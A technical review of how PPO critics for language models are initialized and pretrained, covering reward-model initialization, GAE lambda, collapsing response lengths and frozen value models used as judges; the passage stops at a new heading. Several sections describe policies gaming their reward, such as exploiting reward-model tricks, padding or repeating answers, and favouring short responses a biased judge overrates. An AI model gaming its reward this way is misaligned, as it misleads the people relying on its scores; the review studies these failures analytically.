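In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) doubted that the reward model was the right starting point, because a critic has to assess every step and a reward model only scores whole responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model to be helpful and harmless, and compared a critic copied from the reward model with one that started from the supervised fine-tuned model with a randomly initialized output layer. In another run, they trained only the critic until its loss was close to zero, then started updating the policy.

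The two starting points converged to similar results and differed only in numerical stability early in training. Training the critic first made the policy's training more stable, and Zheng and colleagues recommended it as a replacement for the usual gradual increase in the learning rate. Their final recipe copied the critic from the reward model and then pretrained it. The team ran the comparisons on a subset of the data and stopped them once it had seen enough to compare the methods, so it could have missed a difference that appears late in training.

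The InternLM2 team also compared starting the critic from the reward model with starting it from the supervised model. The critic started from the reward model had larger losses for the first few iterations of PPO. After about 20 iterations, its loss was consistently lower, and the policy trained with it earned higher rewards. *InternLM2 Technical Report* suggests that the early losses reflect a difference between grading responses and forecasting rewards, and that the later advantage comes from what the reward model has learned about assessing responses. One would expect this pattern if the reward model's features help the critic but its initial predictions don't.

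For the released models, the team froze the policy for 50 iterations while the critic trained. If the critic improved about as quickly during this phase as it did in the comparison, the policy never learned from the critic's worst predictions. The main run then took about 400 iterations over 200,000 prompts. The team set λ to 0.99 because larger values gave higher rewards, possibly because the critic's errors were still biasing the updates. The report does not make clear whether the critics in the comparison also had the 50-iteration phase.

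*Tulu 3* tested the practice on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where a verifier gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. One critic started from a general reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The other started from the same model as the policy, which had already been trained on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. The team repeated the comparison at six KL penalty strengths, from 0.1 to 0.001.

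Initializing the critic from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K test score and higher average scores across the project's other evaluations. The team published this result as a plot, without a table of scores. In a separate experiment, adding the reward model's score to the verifier's reward made the policy do worse on GSM8K than using the verifier alone. The reward model's raw outputs can't have been good forecasts of a reward that is either 0 or 10, which again suggests that the critic benefited from the model's features instead.

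The three results don't necessarily conflict. The InternLM2 reward model was trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs, whereas Zheng and colleagues trained theirs on about 30,000 Chinese pairs. With up to eighty times as many comparisons, the InternLM2 model could well have learned more useful features. Longer runs may also have allowed the InternLM2 critic's advantage to appear. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so both explanations are guesses.

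### Newer evidence

These comparisons are old for this field, and they used models that are weak by current standards. Later work mostly pretrains the critic instead, partly because Yuan and colleagues linked starting it from the reward model to shrinking responses in long mathematical reasoning. None of the 2026 experiments below repeats the InternLM2 comparison with text and a preference reward.

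Nikulkov comes closest, with PPO runs on Llama 3.1 8B at λ = 1. A critic copied from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, about as long as the InternLM2 critic took to overtake the critic it was compared with. Nikulkov then froze the policy for the first 25 steps, which gave clearly worse results than training it from the start because the policy learned nothing from the data in those steps.

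That seems to contradict the advice from Zheng and colleagues and the InternLM2 team, but λ can explain the difference. At λ = 1, a bad critic only adds noise, so the policy can still learn something while the critic improves. At the InternLM2 team's λ of 0.99, a bad critic also biases the updates, so waiting for it to improve may be worth the lost steps.

Nikulkov also built a critic from the modified reward model, whose intermediate outputs were useful forecasts from the first step. Gemini 3 Pro compared the resulting policy with one trained the ordinary way on 1,000 prompts. It preferred the new policy on 33.7% and the ordinary one on 34.3%, with ties or inconsistent verdicts on the rest. So at λ = 1, having an inaccurate critic for 20 to 30 steps had no visible effect on overall quality. But the test doesn't isolate the critic, because the modified reward model also supplied the rewards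 for training the new policy.

Two other experiments compare critics that both went through pretraining. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) used a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. Its mean squared error was 0.056 when it started directly from the base model and 0.051 when it first had a round of supervised fine-tuning. *S3AC* (2026) pretrained two critics for a 35-billion-parameter reasoning model, one on 327,680 responses from policies of different strengths and the other on 65,536 responses from the initial policy. After 1,600 gradient steps, the policies trained with these critics averaged 80.78 and 79.86 over seven benchmarks. Neither paper tested a reward-model start in these experiments, but the small gaps suggest that the critic's origin has little effect on average scores after thorough pretraining.

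*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator against HPSv2.1, a reward model of human preferences between pictures. The generator ended with lower reward when its critic was built from HPSv2.1, or from the general image-and-text models CLIP and BLIP, than when it used a new critic that worked on the generator's internal representation. The new critic also had a different architecture and saw different inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of initialization.

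More value pretraining is not always better, at least for image generators. The same paper varied its length and measured scores on GenEval, which checks whether images contain what the prompt asked for. The score rose from 0.54 without pretraining to 0.64 with 15 iterations, then fell to 0.61 with 50 and 0.59 with 100.

### What a higher reward leaves open

The higher rewards that the InternLM2 team reports come from the kind of reward model the policy was exploiting, so they can reflect better responses or more tricks for exploiting it. After each of three rounds of training, the team looked for new tricks in the policy's responses and added preference pairs to teach the reward model to score them lower. It found that 20 to 100 pairs were enough to largely fix the reward model's vulnerability to a given trick.

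A more accurate critic would speed up learning of both good answers and exploits of the reward model. The critic is trained to predict the reward model's score, so a perfect critic predicts the scores of exploits as accurately as those of good answers. Lower critic loss followed by higher reward shows that optimization is working, but it is only weak evidence that people would prefer the result.

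A policy can earn a high reward and still write very poor summaries. In the summarization runs by Huang and colleagues, two 1-billion-parameter policies drifted very far from the reference model and earned higher total rewards even after the KL penalty. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. The 1-billion-parameter reward models were weak to begin with, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs.

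Zheng and colleagues saw the same thing in ordinary PPO. Reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but human and GPT-4 judgments did not improve to match. The failed policies wrote longer, more predictable responses, so the team tracked response length, KL divergence and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is. Their plots for the critic comparison include KL divergence and perplexity, while the other preference-reward comparison reports nothing beyond reward and critic loss. But similar KL divergence only means that two policies moved about equally far from the reference model, possibly in different directions.

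The critics in the failed runs were also initialized from reward models, but the evidence doesn't support blaming the initialization for the failures. Zheng and colleagues stabilized training by constraining the policy, mainly with a KL penalty, and still initialized the critic from the reward model in their final recipe.

*Tulu 3* avoids much of this problem, since an exact match with the right answer is hard to fake. But its comparison of the two critics reports only GSM8K and an overall average, which can hide side effects. In the final 8-billion-parameter run, GSM8K rose from 84.3 to 87.6 and the overall average from 64.4 to 64.8, while the average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. *Tulu 3* gives no such breakdown for the two critics, so their effect on safety or truthfulness is unknown.

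### Which biases a critic could inherit

Reward models have biases that they can pass on. Zheng and colleagues examined the test pairs on which their reward models' scores differed most from human judgments. The Chinese model gave higher scores to much longer responses that included made-up facts. The English model gave low scores to responses that admitted to lacking information. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, the reward model scored a response that wrongly described it as a kind of porridge above one that asked for more details. Such scores can reward a policy for making up an answer instead of admitting that it lacks information.

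Other biases come from the reward model's base language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead.

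They then compared the rankings using two word lists from psychology. One covers agency, meaning individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills". The other covers communion, meaning relationships, with words like "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, with average gaps of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

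The difference was already present in the base models' word probabilities before preference training. To see how long it lasts, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Mitigating the gap took around 100,000 pairs or more in their experiments. Even that amount did not close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still showed a large gap, possibly because the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

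Christian and colleagues expect policies trained on these scores to pick up the same preferences, but they measured only the scores. The preferences would most obviously reach a policy through the reward itself, whichever algorithm is used. With λ below 1, a critic copied from the reward model would add to this only if its predictions for unfinished responses were higher for, say, "freedom" than for "love" by more than the difference in expected reward.

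The study also reveals a gap in the older comparisons. A team normally builds its reward model from its own supervised model, as the InternLM2 team did, so both possible starting points for the critic come from the same pretrained model and may share any preferences it had. Comparing them shows what preference training adds to a critic, but not the effect of a bias that both critics inherited from pretraining.

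### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would keep the policy and the rewards the same, start the critics from reward models with different biases, and measure behavior. A short search of the literature found no such test, though it would not be difficult to run.

The simplest design needs two reward models that differ in one known preference, plus a third that supplies the reward in every run. Planting a preference in one of two otherwise identical models is easier than using a Llama-based and a Gemma-based critic, because a critic has to read the policy's tokens and the two families tokenize text differently. To validate one of their measures, Christian and colleagues similarly fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to favor ten words related to authority.

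Before training any policy, the researchers should check whether the planted preference appears in the reward model's outputs on unfinished responses. An ordinary reward model might show it only at the end token, and the experiment would then find no effect simply because the critic started without the preference at earlier tokens. Nikulkov's modified loss could spread the preference to those tokens. Testing both an ordinary reward model and one trained with this loss would show whether ordinary reward models' usual failure to make useful forecasts from unfinished responses also protects the policy from the bias.

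The researchers should then use each critic to train policies at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1, with and without value pretraining. They should track how often the policy uses the favored words throughout training, because an early effect may fade. They should also track response length, independently judged quality and overconfidence. At λ = 1, the theory predicts more variation between runs but no consistent difference between the two critics in the average early update. At λ = 0.95, it predicts that updates will push the policy toward the favored words while the critic is still wrong.

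Testing two critics, two values of λ and two pretraining options requires eight conditions, or 32 runs with four random seeds per condition. If the critic becomes accurate within about 30 steps, 100 steps per run should be enough to see an early effect and whether it begins to fade. Nikulkov's ordinary PPO setup took 66 seconds per step for an 8-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, the PPO steps for all 32 runs would take about two and a half days on a single machine.

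## Shrinking responses in long mathematical reasoning

The clearest evidence that copying the reward model into the critic can change a policy's behavior comes from training on math problems. In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance used PPO to train a language model to solve competition problems through long written reasoning. They started the critic from a reward model and set λ to 0.95, both carried over from preference training. Responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell.

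### The failed run

The policy was Qwen2.5 32B, an open model. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples, which taught it to write out its reasoning before the answer. They then trained it on past AIME questions and some hard problems they constructed, and tested it on the two most recent years of the competition. A verifier scored only the final answer, giving +1 if it was correct and −1 if it wasn't.

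The advantages are the likely cause of the shorter responses. When the team plotted them by token position, earlier tokens had more positive advantages. Several other common causes don't apply here. The verifier didn't favor short answers, and the team set the KL penalty to zero, so it couldn't have discouraged long responses, as it may do in other PPO runs. The limit on response length could have had that effect, but later runs with a better critic also had a limit and didn't collapse.

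### Why rising predictions could shorten answers

Yuan and colleagues trace the shrinking to the reward model's low outputs on unfinished text. A critic copied from the reward model gives higher values as the response nears its end, and PPO treats each rise as progress, even if the chance of a correct answer hasn't changed. The researchers conclude that this bias accumulates along the response, so the policy learns to favor early tokens and writes shorter answers.

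The last step needs more explanation. A 5,000-token response and a 500-token response both have a hundredth token, so extra credit at that position doesn't favor either one. An error shared by all possible next tokens cancels out, like any baseline. The bias also can't accumulate much at λ = 0.95. If the critic's output rose steadily by 3 points over 3,000 tokens, this would add only about 0.02 to a typical token's advantage.

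The error can shorten responses only if it favors some next tokens over others. It probably does, because some tokens make the response look closer to finished. This is an inference from the GAE formula, and the ByteDance team didn't test it.

Suppose the policy can either state an answer now or check its work first, and the critic's output at that point is −2. Answering now takes 10 more tokens and gives a wrong answer. Checking first takes 500 more tokens and leads to the correct answer. On both paths, the critic's output rises in equal steps to +1 just before the end of the response.

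| The next token begins | Final reward | Its advantage, λ = 0.95 | Its advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer, 10 more tokens | −1 | 1.21 | 1 |
| A check that finds the right answer, 500 more tokens | +1 | 0.12 | 3 |

At λ = 1, the token that begins the check gets the larger advantage, as it should. At λ = 0.95, the token that begins the wrong answer gets an advantage ten times as large as the other token's. This happens because the critic's output rises by 0.3 per token on the short path and by 0.006 on the long one, and the reward for the correct answer comes too many tokens later to make up the difference.

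These numbers are invented, but −2 is an ordinary output for a reward model. *VAPO* gives −4 to 4 as an example range. The verifier's lowest reward is −1, so when the critic outputs −2, even a wrong answer can get a positive advantage if it comes soon enough.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an explanation for length changes in PPO that doesn't require a badly initialized critic. When the loss is averaged over each response's tokens, each token in a long response gets a smaller share of the reward or penalty. The paper argues that, with λ below 1, PPO then favors shorter responses if the reward is positive and longer ones if it is negative. Most answers were probably wrong early in ByteDance's training, so this effect should have made responses longer. They became shorter, which supports the explanation based on the critic.

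### Training the critic first

Yuan and colleagues propose value pretraining as the main remedy. They freeze the policy, keep sampling responses from it, and train the critic to predict the final reward directly, using λ = 1 for its targets. Once the loss is low enough, they save the critic and load it at the start of each policy-training run. With a pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed.

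Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) combines critic pretraining with decoupled GAE. The critic keeps λ = 1 after pretraining, while the policy uses a lower λ to reduce noise in its advantages.

The table below shows the results with a context limit of 8,000 tokens. Pass@1 is the share of correct attempts, and pass@32 is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces contains competitive programming problems.

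| Method | AIME pass@1 | GPQA | Codeforces | AIME pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 38.7 | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | – | – | 63.0 |
| VC-PPO without decoupling | 29.4 | 46.9 | 9.9 | 66.7 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.6 | 11.4 | 76.6 |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9. They were nearly tied on GPQA, where VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 49.4, and on Codeforces, where they scored 12.8 and 12.6. These scores are useful only for comparing the two methods. By October 2026, a 35-billion-parameter model trained with *S3AC* had scored 93.1 on the 2024 AIME.

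The amount of pretraining also made a difference. The team compared three critics after 100 steps of policy training:

| Value pretraining steps | AIME pass@1 | GPQA | Codeforces | AIME pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6 | 43.9 | 7.7 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 48.5 | 8.6 | 63.3 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 48.4 | 8.9 | 63.6 |

Going from 50 to 100 steps improved every measure, which fits Yuan and colleagues' view that the slow second stage of pretraining teaches the critic which tokens help. They suggest that the critic may have overfitted by 150 steps, but the drop there is less convincing. Only AIME pass@1 clearly fell, and one year's AIME has 30 problems, so 5 points equals one and a half problems.

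### Two changes at once

Value pretraining alone seems to have raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 29.4. However, another experiment in the same paper suggests that λ changed too. The team pretrained the critic, kept its λ at 1 and varied the policy's:

| Policy's λ | AIME pass@1 | GPQA | Codeforces | AIME pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 | 70.0 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 | 73.3 |
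| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 | 76.7 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 | 66.7 |

The scores at λ = 1 match those of "VC-PPO without decoupling" except on Codeforces, where they are 8.4 and 9.9 respectively. The run without decoupling therefore probably used λ = 1 for both networks, whereas the failed PPO run used 0.95 for both. Similarly, the full VC-PPO scores are closer to the row for λ = 0.99 than to the row for 0.95, the value in the paper's description of the setup.

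Changing λ to 1 could have stopped the shrinkage without pretraining the critic. At λ = 1, the critic's errors don't shift the average update, so the preference for quick answers in the example above disappears. The paper has no run that combines a copied critic with λ = 1, and none that uses separate λ values without pretraining, so we can't tell from its results how much of the gain from 5.6 to 29.4 came from pretraining the critic.

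Yuan and colleagues also don't describe the reward model. Knowing its training data and the scale of its scores would help readers understand why the critic's outputs were so misleading and judge whether other reward models would cause the same problem.

The λ experiment shows how useful an accurate critic can be. With a pretrained critic, the policy scored 12 points higher at λ = 0.95 than at λ = 1, even though the final reward has almost no direct influence on early tokens at 0.95. Bootstrapping probably caused the failed run, but it helped once the critic's predictions were good enough.

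The best λ may lie outside the values the team tried. Venkatraman and colleagues note that this study and several others compared λ = 1 only with values so low that the final reward had little influence. In their own experiment on reasoning puzzles, λ = 0.999888 gave significantly higher rewards than λ = 1. That value preserves about 40% of the final reward's weight at the first of 8,192 tokens.

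### The run without pretraining

A month later, *VAPO*, another ByteDance paper, reported one of the missing runs. The team again trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO, this time without supervised fine-tuning first. In the plain PPO run, which used λ = 0.95 and a critic initialized from a reward model, responses became much shorter, and the model answered questions directly without reasoning. This would be expected if the critic's errors favored tokens that lead straight to an answer.

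The team then made seven changes to PPO and measured how removing each one affected average accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| All changes except value pretraining | 11 |
| All except separate λ values | 33 |
| All except length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| All except a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| All except equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
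| All except extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| All except repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| All seven changes | 60 |

Value pretraining made the largest difference by far. Without it, training collapsed as it did with plain PPO, even though the critic learned from λ = 1 targets and the policy's λ adapted to response length. The full method reached 60 to 61 in three runs, so variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the 49-point drop without value pretraining. DAPO, a critic-free method derived from GRPO, had scored 50 with the same base model.

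This comparison isolates the critic's initial state much better than the VC-PPO study. Both critics came from a reward model, but one trained for 50 steps before the policy started to change. The result still depends on bootstrapping, because the team's settings gave the final reward almost no weight in the advantages of early tokens, even with length-adaptive λ. A critic copied from a reward model might not cause a collapse at λ = 1, but neither ByteDance paper reports such a run.

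### Whether the reward model is to blame

Both ByteDance studies show that an unprepared critic can ruin training, but neither compared initializing the critic from a reward model with initializing it another way. Any untrained critic might have done the same damage, in which case the reward model was not the specific cause.

Critics that aren't initialized from a reward model can also be very inaccurate. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, using a critic with the same architecture and a new value head. In a run without critic warm-up, the critic's explained variance started at −33.6, meaning its errors had about 35 times the variance of the rewards. The explained variance was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps.

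In another run, the critic had first trained on a separate set of about 14,600 tasks, and its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different rewards and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the bad critic harmed the policy. In tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues found that a faster-learning critic predicted rewards much better, but the policy's reward stayed flat.

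*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of how models learn to use tools, found clearer harm from skipping critic warm-up. Its critic was a small value head attached to the policy's own network. Without warm-up, the policy scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The critic's predicted chance of success was off by 0.238 on average, compared with 0.043 after warm-up on a selected mixture of responses. Some of the damage occurred because the new head's early gradients disrupted weights it shared with the policy.

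An untrained critic can cause problems whichever model it is initialized from, but the reward model may determine the direction of the error. By the GAE formula, a critic favors ending the response early if its outputs are too low and continuing if they are too high. If most answers are wrong and earn −1, the near-zero outputs of a new value head are too high, so they should initially push the policy toward longer responses. Repeating ByteDance's failed run with a new value head would test whether the reward model caused the shrinkage, and would require changing only the critic's initial weights.

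### When warm-up made no difference

Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from critic warm-up in their runs on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve. Their starting recipe differed from the one in ByteDance's VC-PPO study in ways that should make a bad initial critic less harmful. It used λ = 1, so the critic's errors didn't bias the policy's updates. The critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's, compared with twice in the VC-PPO study. The runs also lasted 1,500 iterations, which left plenty of time to recover from a poor start.

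Nikulkov got a similar result in a preference-training experiment, also at λ = 1, where freezing the policy while the critic improved only wasted data. Together, the studies suggest that value pretraining matters most when the policy relies heavily on bootstrapping and the critic learns slowly. But the studies also differ in model size and task, and none has varied λ and pretraining independently with a critic copied from a reward model.

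Most teams now warm up the critic anyway, since it takes little compute. Qi and colleagues did so for 15 iterations in their larger experiments. Wei and colleagues started all their language-model PPO runs from a critic pretrained for 200 or 250 updates. The pretraining took about half a GPU-hour for mathematics and 50 GPU-hours for terminal tasks, out of roughly 21,000 for all their language-model experiments.

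Warm-up improves only the start of training. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave every method they compared a 30-step critic warm-up, but runs with ordinary PPO and VAPO's method still often collapsed later.

### How the critic's training data can affect length

Pretraining can itself bias the critic against long responses. In the *S3AC* experiments, only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. A critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses therefore learns that very long reasoning almost always fails. That is accurate at first, but it could discourage long reasoning later if the critic doesn't keep up with the policy's improvement.

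*S3AC* reduced this risk by adding responses from stronger policies to the pretraining data. Early in training, the resulting critic predicted rewards better than the critic pretrained without those responses, which partly caught up as it learned from new ones. The broader data set was also much larger, so its variety may not explain the whole improvement.

Zhou and colleagues found a case in which excluding unfinished responses from training made responses too long. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with responses limited to 32,768 tokens. Some developers exclude responses that hit such a limit because the score of an unfinished response is a noisy measure of its reasoning. When the team excluded them from both the policy's and the critic's updates, nearly all responses eventually hit the limit. The average reward of finished responses kept improving, but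 the overall reward stayed low.

A critic trained only on finished responses predicts their average reward, which is usually higher than the average over all responses. Zhou and colleagues proved that if this critic is perfectly trained and the whole response is treated as one action, the policy learns to maximize its reward among finished responses, which gives it no direct incentive to finish.

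Excluding unfinished responses from the policy's updates but keeping them in the critic's training data led to fewer responses hitting the length limit and a higher overall reward. Because the critic was trained on many unfinished responses, it predicted a lower average reward, so a finished response with a typical score got a positive advantage. Training still wasn't fully stable. Near step 160, the share of unfinished responses jumped again and the reward dropped.

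## Using a frozen value model as the judge

A critic that keeps training can correct its early errors. Freezing the critic before the policy starts to change saves the compute needed to train it further, but makes its errors permanent. Two recent methods also use the frozen critic to judge which responses are good, so policy training uses no verifier or reward model. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO). The name is a little misleading, because the policy does receive a reward from the critic.

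### How accurate the critic was

Li and colleagues took their critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics problems. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned on 45,000 worked solutions. The critic started from the same fine-tuned weights with a new value head, and learned at λ = 1 to predict whether a verifier would accept the final answer. After 800 steps and 563,200 verified responses, they froze the critic and used it to continue training the policy from step 700 of that run.

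The critic's explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55. Its average prediction started near −5.5, although the rewards were only 0 or 1, and took about 20 steps to reach the average reward. Critics that aren't copied from reward models can therefore also start with predictions that are far too low. This makes it less certain that the reward model caused the responses to shrink in ByteDance's runs.

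To judge responses, a critic also has to rank them. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. With all problems pooled, AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.965 across nine checkpoints. A critic can raise pooled AUC partly by recognizing easy problems, so the team also compared attempts at the same problem. Within-problem AUC rose from 0.765 to 0.842, and was 0.837 for the checkpoint they froze. Ranking the attempts by length alone, shortest first, gave 0.583.

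Even the within-problem AUC somewhat overstates the frozen critic's ability to judge attempts, because many attempts hit the 5,120-token limit and were rarely correct, which made them easy to rank below the others. Among finished attempts, the critic's AUC was 0.746. The critic was also nearly useless early in a response. Its within-problem AUC was 0.526 after 256 tokens and reached 0.84 only after about 4,000.

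### The bias against long answers

Longer responses got lower scores, partly because they were less often correct. Of the shortest tenth of responses, 92% were correct, compared with 14% of those at the length limit. But scores also fell with length among responses with the same outcome. Correct responses averaged 0.92 when short and 0.61 when long, and incorrect ones averaged 0.37 when short and 0.17 when long. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43.

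This can happen even if the critic was trained well. If the critic can't determine for certain whether an answer is right, and long answers are more often wrong, it minimizes its average error by predicting lower values for long answers. Those values will be too low for the long answers that happen to be correct. They are still useful as predictions, but a policy that maximizes them can raise its score by writing less, whether or not its answers improve.

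In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, the policy largely stopped reasoning, and its responses shrank by 73% within 100 steps. The average score went from 0.19 above the true success rate to 0.70 above it, while validation accuracy fell 17 points by step 100 and 32 by step 230. That run used an earlier policy and critic, but the final pair showed a milder form of the same failure.

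Li and colleagues then tried to correct the score for length. They sorted a sample of responses into length bands. For each band, they measured how far the scores of correct responses departed from the average for all correct responses, did the same for incorrect responses, and subtracted the mean of the two departures from the score. Separating correct from incorrect responses preserved the legitimate part of the trend. Some runs used the corrected score as the reward, while others used a reward of 1 if the corrected score exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise.

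The table shows accuracy on AIME 2026, where the policy started at 21.2%. The strength of a correction is how much it varies among responses to the same problem, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect responses.

| Reward and baseline | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, critic still training | about 0 | 25.0 | 21.7 |
| Continuous score, no correction | −35% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
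| Continuous score, correction strength 16% | −4% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| Continuous score, strength 34% | +13% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| Continuous score, strength 56% | +34% | 29.2 | 16.2 |
| Same score at 56%, group-relative advantages | +33% | 28.3 | 15.8 |
| Corrected score with threshold, average of three runs | −2% to −7% | 25.7 | 21.2 |

The policy trained with the strongest continuous correction outscored the one trained on verifier rewards, then fell below its own starting score. Its peak of 29.2 is the best of many noisy evaluations on 30 problems. Adjusting for that selection lowers the peak to 25.7, which is still above the thresholded runs' range of 21.4 to 22.7.

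During the decline, the policy repeated its answer more and more, from an average of 1.8 times per response at the start to 68 times by step 250, and 91% of responses never closed their reasoning. The length correction probably encouraged this. It added 0.237 more to the longest responses than to the shortest, almost as much as the 0.256 gap between correct and incorrect responses. The correction was meant to offset the lower raw scores of long responses, but this policy's raw scores didn't fall as its responses grew, so padding an answer raised its corrected score.

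The critic still ranked this policy's responses well throughout. Its overall AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.932, but even the lower figure would look excellent in most evaluations of a reward model. Evidently, a high AUC on sampled responses doesn't show that a score is safe to maximize.

### The same reward without the value baseline

In these runs the critic was both the reward and the baseline, so its bias could have affected the policy through either role. Li and colleagues separated the two in the run with group-relative advantages, which kept the continuous score at 56% strength but replaced the critic's baseline with GRPO's comparison among responses to the same prompt. The policy made gains, lengthened its responses and lost accuracy almost exactly as before. In both runs, 97% of the final training responses hit the length limit.

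The exploit persisted without the value baseline, so the biased reward was enough to cause it. With one run of each kind, the experiment can't rule out a small contribution from the baseline, but the near-identical results make one unlikely.

GRPO reached both the gain and the failure sooner. Its best average validation score came at step 40 instead of step 110, and more than 90% of its responses hit the limit from step 150 instead of step 231. Li and colleagues point out that the length correction differs between responses in a group, so subtracting the group mean doesn't remove it, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges its share of the advantage. Suppose four responses are all correct and score 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 only because their lengths differ. GRPO turns these scores into advantages from −1.34 to +1.34. With a verifier, all four would have scored 1, so their advantages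 would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

The algebra explains why the two roles differ so much. Write the judge's score as $R + e$, where $R$ is the true reward and $e$ the error. The expected update then follows

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R + e] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[e]$$

The second term pushes the policy toward responses that the judge overrates. It vanishes if the judge's error is the same for every response to a prompt. Otherwise, the best policy under the judge can differ from the best policy under the true reward, and more samples or a better baseline won't fix this.

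Suppose a careful method with long answers solves 90% of problems and a quick method with short answers solves 70%. If a frozen value model is the judge and scores every long answer 0.3 too low, the careful method averages 0.6 and the quick one 0.7. The policy then learns the quick method and loses 20 points of accuracy. Now suppose a verifier gives the reward and the value model is only the baseline, with λ = 1. If the value model's prediction before the policy chooses a method is 0.3 too low, both methods' advantages rise by 0.3, so the careful method keeps its lead of 0.2.

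With λ below 1, the critic's errors would bias the updates even in this role, and freezing the critic would make that bias last for the whole run.

*Length Value Model* (2026) draws the same distinction for a network that predicts how much text remains. Adding the network's output to the objective changes the task by rewarding shorter or longer text, but using it only to aid learning need not change the task.

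### What the threshold fixed

Once a response's score passes the threshold, raising it further adds no reward, so the policy gains much less by changing response length. The length correction was still necessary, because a fixed threshold of 0.6 on the uncorrected score shortened responses by 20% in 100 steps and lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

The three thresholded runs stayed stable for 310 to 378 steps, and one of them, tested after 300 steps, averaged 41.1% over four benchmarks. PPO with verifier rewards scored 41.8%. I find this match less impressive than it sounds because the starting policy already scored 40.0%, less than two points below PPO. Training the critic had also used verifier judgments on more than half a million responses.

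The policy kept finding responses that the judge wrongly rewarded, but more slowly. The share of responses that earned a reward exceeded the share that were correct by 0.5 to 1 percentage point at the start and 4.5 to 5.4 points at step 300. Using the verifier's reward for a random half of the responses kept the gap to 1.3 points.

Larger changes in the responses made the frozen judge fail outright. When Li and colleagues cut the length limit to 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of responses finished, and only 21% of those scoring above the threshold were correct. A policy trained on the raw score under that limit lost 10 points of validation accuracy. At 4,096 tokens, about half of the responses were unfinished, and training worked only after the team refitted the length correction and the threshold.

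Another remedy is to keep updating the judge. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a small classifier to tell expert answers from the policy's own, using eight features such as helpfulness and length. They used its output as the reward for GRPO. With a frozen classifier, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model's responses grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. When they regularly refitted the classifier to the policy's latest responses, length stayed near 648 tokens. A language-model judge then preferred the policy to the original model in 85.8% of decided comparisons, up from 58.1% with the frozen classifier.

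Neither run had a critic, so this is again an exploit of the reward alone. The contrast was much weaker when training started from a model without the extra fine-tuning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, also describes monitoring response length during training and recalibrating the reward model when responses grew longer. Testing for length bias beforehand had often failed to prevent it.

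### A frozen value model for human preferences

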